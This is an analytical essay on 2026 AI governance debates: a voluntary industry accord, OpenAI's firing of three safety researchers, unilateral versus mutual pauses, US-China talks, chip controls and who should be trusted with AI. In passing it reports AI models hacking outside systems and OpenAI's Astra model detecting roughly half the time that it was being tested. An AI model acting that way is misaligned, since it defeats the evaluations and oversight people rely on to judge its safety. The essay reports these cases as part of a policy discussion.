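*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". Amodei, who runs one of the AI companies, signed it but told reporters it was only a start. Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Their responses to the accord reflected different amounts of trust in the companies.

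The accord could make each company easier to inspect. But the companies appoint their own auditors and committees, and they promise to work carefully without agreeing to any limit on their speed. According to the accord, lawmakers might later make these steps mandatory. Until they do, a company that stops cooperating risks little except its reputation.

Internal checks also depend on whether managers listen. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

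Ten days after the signing, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with the outside evaluator METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

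Outsiders can't easily tell which account is right, so the case is weak evidence about OpenAI's motives. It is better evidence about the accord, because auditors learn a lot from employees, and employees who don't know what they may safely tell an auditor will probably say less. The three researchers said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement.

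Companies sometimes make expensive decisions for safety. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, says OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. But she adds that Astra detected about half the time that researchers were testing it, and that OpenAI released the model even though the testers said they couldn't tell whether it was safe. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. So the reliability of OpenAI's promises depends on its least careful rival, even if its executives are completely sincere.

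Anthropic's six-week training delay has a similar weakness. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. They think their model somewhat underestimates the effect. They expect more from Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research, which would postpone full automation of that research by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. The 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require would postpone it by about two months. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference between the two waits to pressure from investors who want new models quickly.

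Companies' lobbying shows how much outside restraint they will accept. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin describes the draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated before Amodei published his stricter principles. Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could have stopped a training run only by personally approving a detailed case and taking it to one court in Washington. The government would have had to show an imminent risk and prove that no milder measure would work, and any order would have expired after 45 days. Wiblin doubts that a credible 10 percent chance of human extinction in the following year would clearly have met that standard.

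Evidence that companies behave badly under competition supports the case for binding rules on them. It supports the case for a national project much less, because it doesn't show that a government would behave well.

### Whether a government can act and whether it will act fairly

Trust in government involves judging both whether it can control AI and whether it will use that power well, and a single event can move the two judgements in opposite directions. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to ban Anthropic's Claude Fable model. In *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*, the podcaster Liron Shapira, who wants a pause, welcomed the ban because it showed that the government could stop an AI model, although he thought officials had bad motives and had handled it "like a clown show". In the same discussion, Prakash Narayanan agreed that the industry had been deluded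 to think itself untouchable. But he said that such unstructured regulation looked selective and almost vengeful, and gave people in technology a reason to mistrust the government.

Both reactions make sense. Someone who wants a halt mainly needs to know that a government can act, whereas Amodei's plan depends on officials judging each model fairly. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic likewise gives grounds for both confidence and alarm. A halt would eventually require officials to be fair too, because they would have to decide who could run which models and when to end it.

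People can support government regulation of AI without trusting the government much. Lifland expects regulators to make many disputed decisions about which models to block, but he would still give them that power because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026 the United States announced a regular AI dialogue with China and the hotline for AI incidents that Amodei praised. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump afterwards spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while the Chinese account said that AI should always remain under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written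 statement from the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

The talks make an agreement somewhat more likely, but they are little evidence of whether either side would keep one, because there is no text yet to comply with. They also follow a hostile autumn, in which Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown and, Alberto reports, Xi called it a "Cold War playbook".

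Supporters of a halt or an internationally controlled slowdown try to design agreements that require as little trust as possible. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would require chip factories, data centres and large buyers to register with their governments and accept inspections. The chips would eventually carry software that lets either the United States or China stop them at any time. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* calls such a deal "trustless" because neither side could cheat.

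Critics replied that this would require a surveillance state. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, answered that the United States already regulates drugs such as Xanax in much the same way. Factories and pharmacies register, submit to inspections and protect their stock from theft, and a month's supply still costs about $14. This is a good answer to the fear of a police state but less helpful on cheating, because a government that wants to hide chips has far more resources than a dishonest pharmacist and controls its own inspectors.

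Two Berkeley professors, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, would go further and make cheating physically difficult. With more than two dozen colleagues, they proposed in October that factories stop making chips that can train frontier models. For about ten years, factories would instead make "inference-only" chips, which run existing models but can't efficiently train new ones, as Holliday explains in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. States would need to rely less on each other's promises about future data centres, but they would still have to account for existing training chips.

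The more machines can check compliance, the fewer people will reject an agreement simply because they distrust the other side. Some company leaders say this distrust is their main objection to a pause. In a January interview that Shapira replayed in *Special Report*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country joined, but that the coordination was hard. If we take him at his word, he disagrees with MIRI mainly about what other developers would do. But a company gives up little by supporting a pause on a condition that nobody expects to be met.

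### The argument over stopping alone

Debates about pausing often confuse a mutual pause with a unilateral one. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* makes fun of this with an imaginary opponent who hears a proposal for both countries to stop and keeps answering that China will race ahead. In November 2026, people who wanted a mutual pause had a serious argument about a unilateral one.

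Scott Alexander began the exchange with *Against SURA*. SURA, or "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", is the view that careful companies should stop building frontier AI and their worried employees should quit, whatever everyone else does. As Zvi recounts in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander prefers a global pause (Plan A) but thinks it probably won't happen, and he wants to protect a fallback (Plan C). Under Plan C, the companies that care most about alignment would build up a lead, pause together when AI was about to become truly dangerous, and use the lead to make one system safe. They would release it just before less careful companies caught up. If everyone who worried about alignment had already quit, nobody would be left to carry out this plan.

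Alexander puts the overall chance of doom at 25 percent, and thinks a very good version of Plan C would work more than 90 percent of the time. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong found it "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months. That part of the argument is about how hard alignment is. Zvi respects the view that Plan C is almost hopeless, but isn't fully convinced.

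Zvi and Alexander also disagree about the companies. Zvi lists several ways doom could be more than 90 percent likely. One is that a workable method exists but the laboratories fail to carry it out, which he thinks is very likely given their current performance. He expects reasonable forms of protest to help Plan C as well as Plan A, because resignations draw attention and put pressure on the companies that remain.

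In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Buterin objects that Plan C depends on knowing who the good guys are. A blunt American nationalist and a thoughtful alignment researcher can both reason that AI is dangerous, that their own side is good, and that their side should therefore build it first. Buterin uses an old essay of Alexander's against him. The essay argued that people should prefer methods that work better for those who are right, such as logical debate, over methods that work equally well for anybody, such as violence. Buterin thinks a race for the most powerful AI is a method of the second kind, like violence.

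Alexander replied that he had repeatedly put a mutual pause first and a pause among the careful companies second. He denied only that one side should surrender if both failed. He compared SURA to asking good people to desert the Ukrainian army because war is evil. In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Pace (2026) instead imagines drug cartels arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arming to overthrow it first, planning to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

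Neither analogy settles the disputed question, because each assumes an answer to it. Deserting looks foolish because a Ukrainian victory doesn't endanger Ukraine, while joining a private army looks foolish because its victory might be as bad as the cartels'. To choose between the analogies, a person has to decide how much safer a careful company's superintelligence would be than a careless one's, which depends on both the difficulty of alignment and the character of the company.

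Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, thinks Alexander attacked the weakest form of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a frontier company announces that it has stopped training more capable models, defines the pause to suit its own teams, and moves people to alignment research and products instead of firing them. If nobody follows, it resumes training. Irving also argues that promising to pause only if others do would be no easier for a company, since it would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals.

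An example with invented numbers shows how much less trust his version needs. Suppose that stopping, whether permanently or briefly, cuts the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points if rivals follow. If they don't, a permanent withdrawal by the most careful company adds 5 points, and a short pause adds only 1. The permanent withdrawal is then worth it if the chance that rivals follow is above one in three, while the short pause only needs a chance above one in eleven. Alexander's objection is therefore much stronger against a company that leaves the field for good than against one that stops for a few months to see how rivals respond.

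Anthropic's delay is the closest real example, but it is a poor test because the company didn't make the delay depend on what its rivals did.

Alexander later suggested giving employees more power, which would make Plan C less dependent on executives. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* points out that negotiations between unions face less legal suspicion than negotiations between companies. If staff at OpenAI and Anthropic both refused to build a dangerous system, neither company would fall behind by giving in. He thinks this would work because good AI researchers are almost irreplaceable, so companies hate to fire them. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers is some evidence against this, although firing three people is easier than firing dozens who have organised across companies.

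### Interests, ideology and timing

These differences may come from people favouring whatever suits their employers or sponsors, rather than from trust. Amodei wants several companies to keep building AI, and he runs one that went public in November. Basu reports that its leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion but also included a warning that the technology could pose existential risks. Nicholas Decker, an economics blogger who also opposes SURA, discloses that the company Mechanize sponsors his writing and promises that this doesn't affect his views.

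But people's employers don't fully explain their positions. Amodei wants a law that would restrain his own company, although it might also help the company stay near the top. Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, treats the ability to hold back AI development as one of three requirements for safety in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, along with technical progress and good estimates of risk. Aschenbrenner had already left OpenAI when he called for the government to take charge. Influence may also run the other way, because people who already trust a company are more likely to take a job there. Someone's employer is therefore a reason to check their arguments more carefully, but only weak evidence that they are insincere.

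Ideology is harder to separate from trust because it helps shape whom people trust. Thierer, who favours free markets, opposes nationalisation, and Buterin, who created a system designed to work without a central authority, fears centralised AI. Naam draws on family stories about life under an Egyptian dictatorship. Such experiences also shape how far people trust powerful institutions. Ideology seems to influence views on who should own AI more than views on how fast it should advance. Rodriguez says two thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast.

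Timing is the strongest alternative to trust as an explanation for these positions. Buterin writes that if AI is for now only as important as the industrial revolution, it seems natural to share it widely so that a few people in one country don't dominate it. But he says that if superintelligence is less than three years away, it seems natural to ask why anyone is still building it. Timing also explains why some people's preferred policies change. Aschenbrenner accepts that regulation might be enough if AI developed slowly. In 2023 Amodei thought a pause was pointless, but he now wants a slower pace.

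Yet people with very different timelines can agree on policy. In *Three Points on AI Safety*, Decker (2026) sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, but he still sides with Alexander. He argues that safety takes money and time, so companies can invest in it only if they have a lead and some market power, and that a pause by the leaders would let riskier companies catch up. People with similar timelines can also disagree. Aschenbrenner and MIRI both expect superintelligence soon after AI automates research, but Aschenbrenner wants a race and MIRI wants a halt. Short timelines make the choice more urgent, but people still have to judge which institution could act in time.

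Survey data could separate these explanations, but no published survey seems to have measured both how hard people think alignment is and how much consolidation they want. Rethink Priorities came fairly close in 2023, when it asked people who knew the field of AI governance how likely they thought an existential catastrophe from AI was, when they expected transformative AI, and which governance goals they wanted funded. But people's estimates of catastrophe depend partly on how well they expect governments and companies to behave, so two people could both answer 30 percent, one because she thinks alignment is hard and the other because he thinks the companies are reckless. A better survey would have respondents separately estimate the chance that alignment fails under each structure, the chance that a halt would hold, and the chance that the people in charge would abuse their power.
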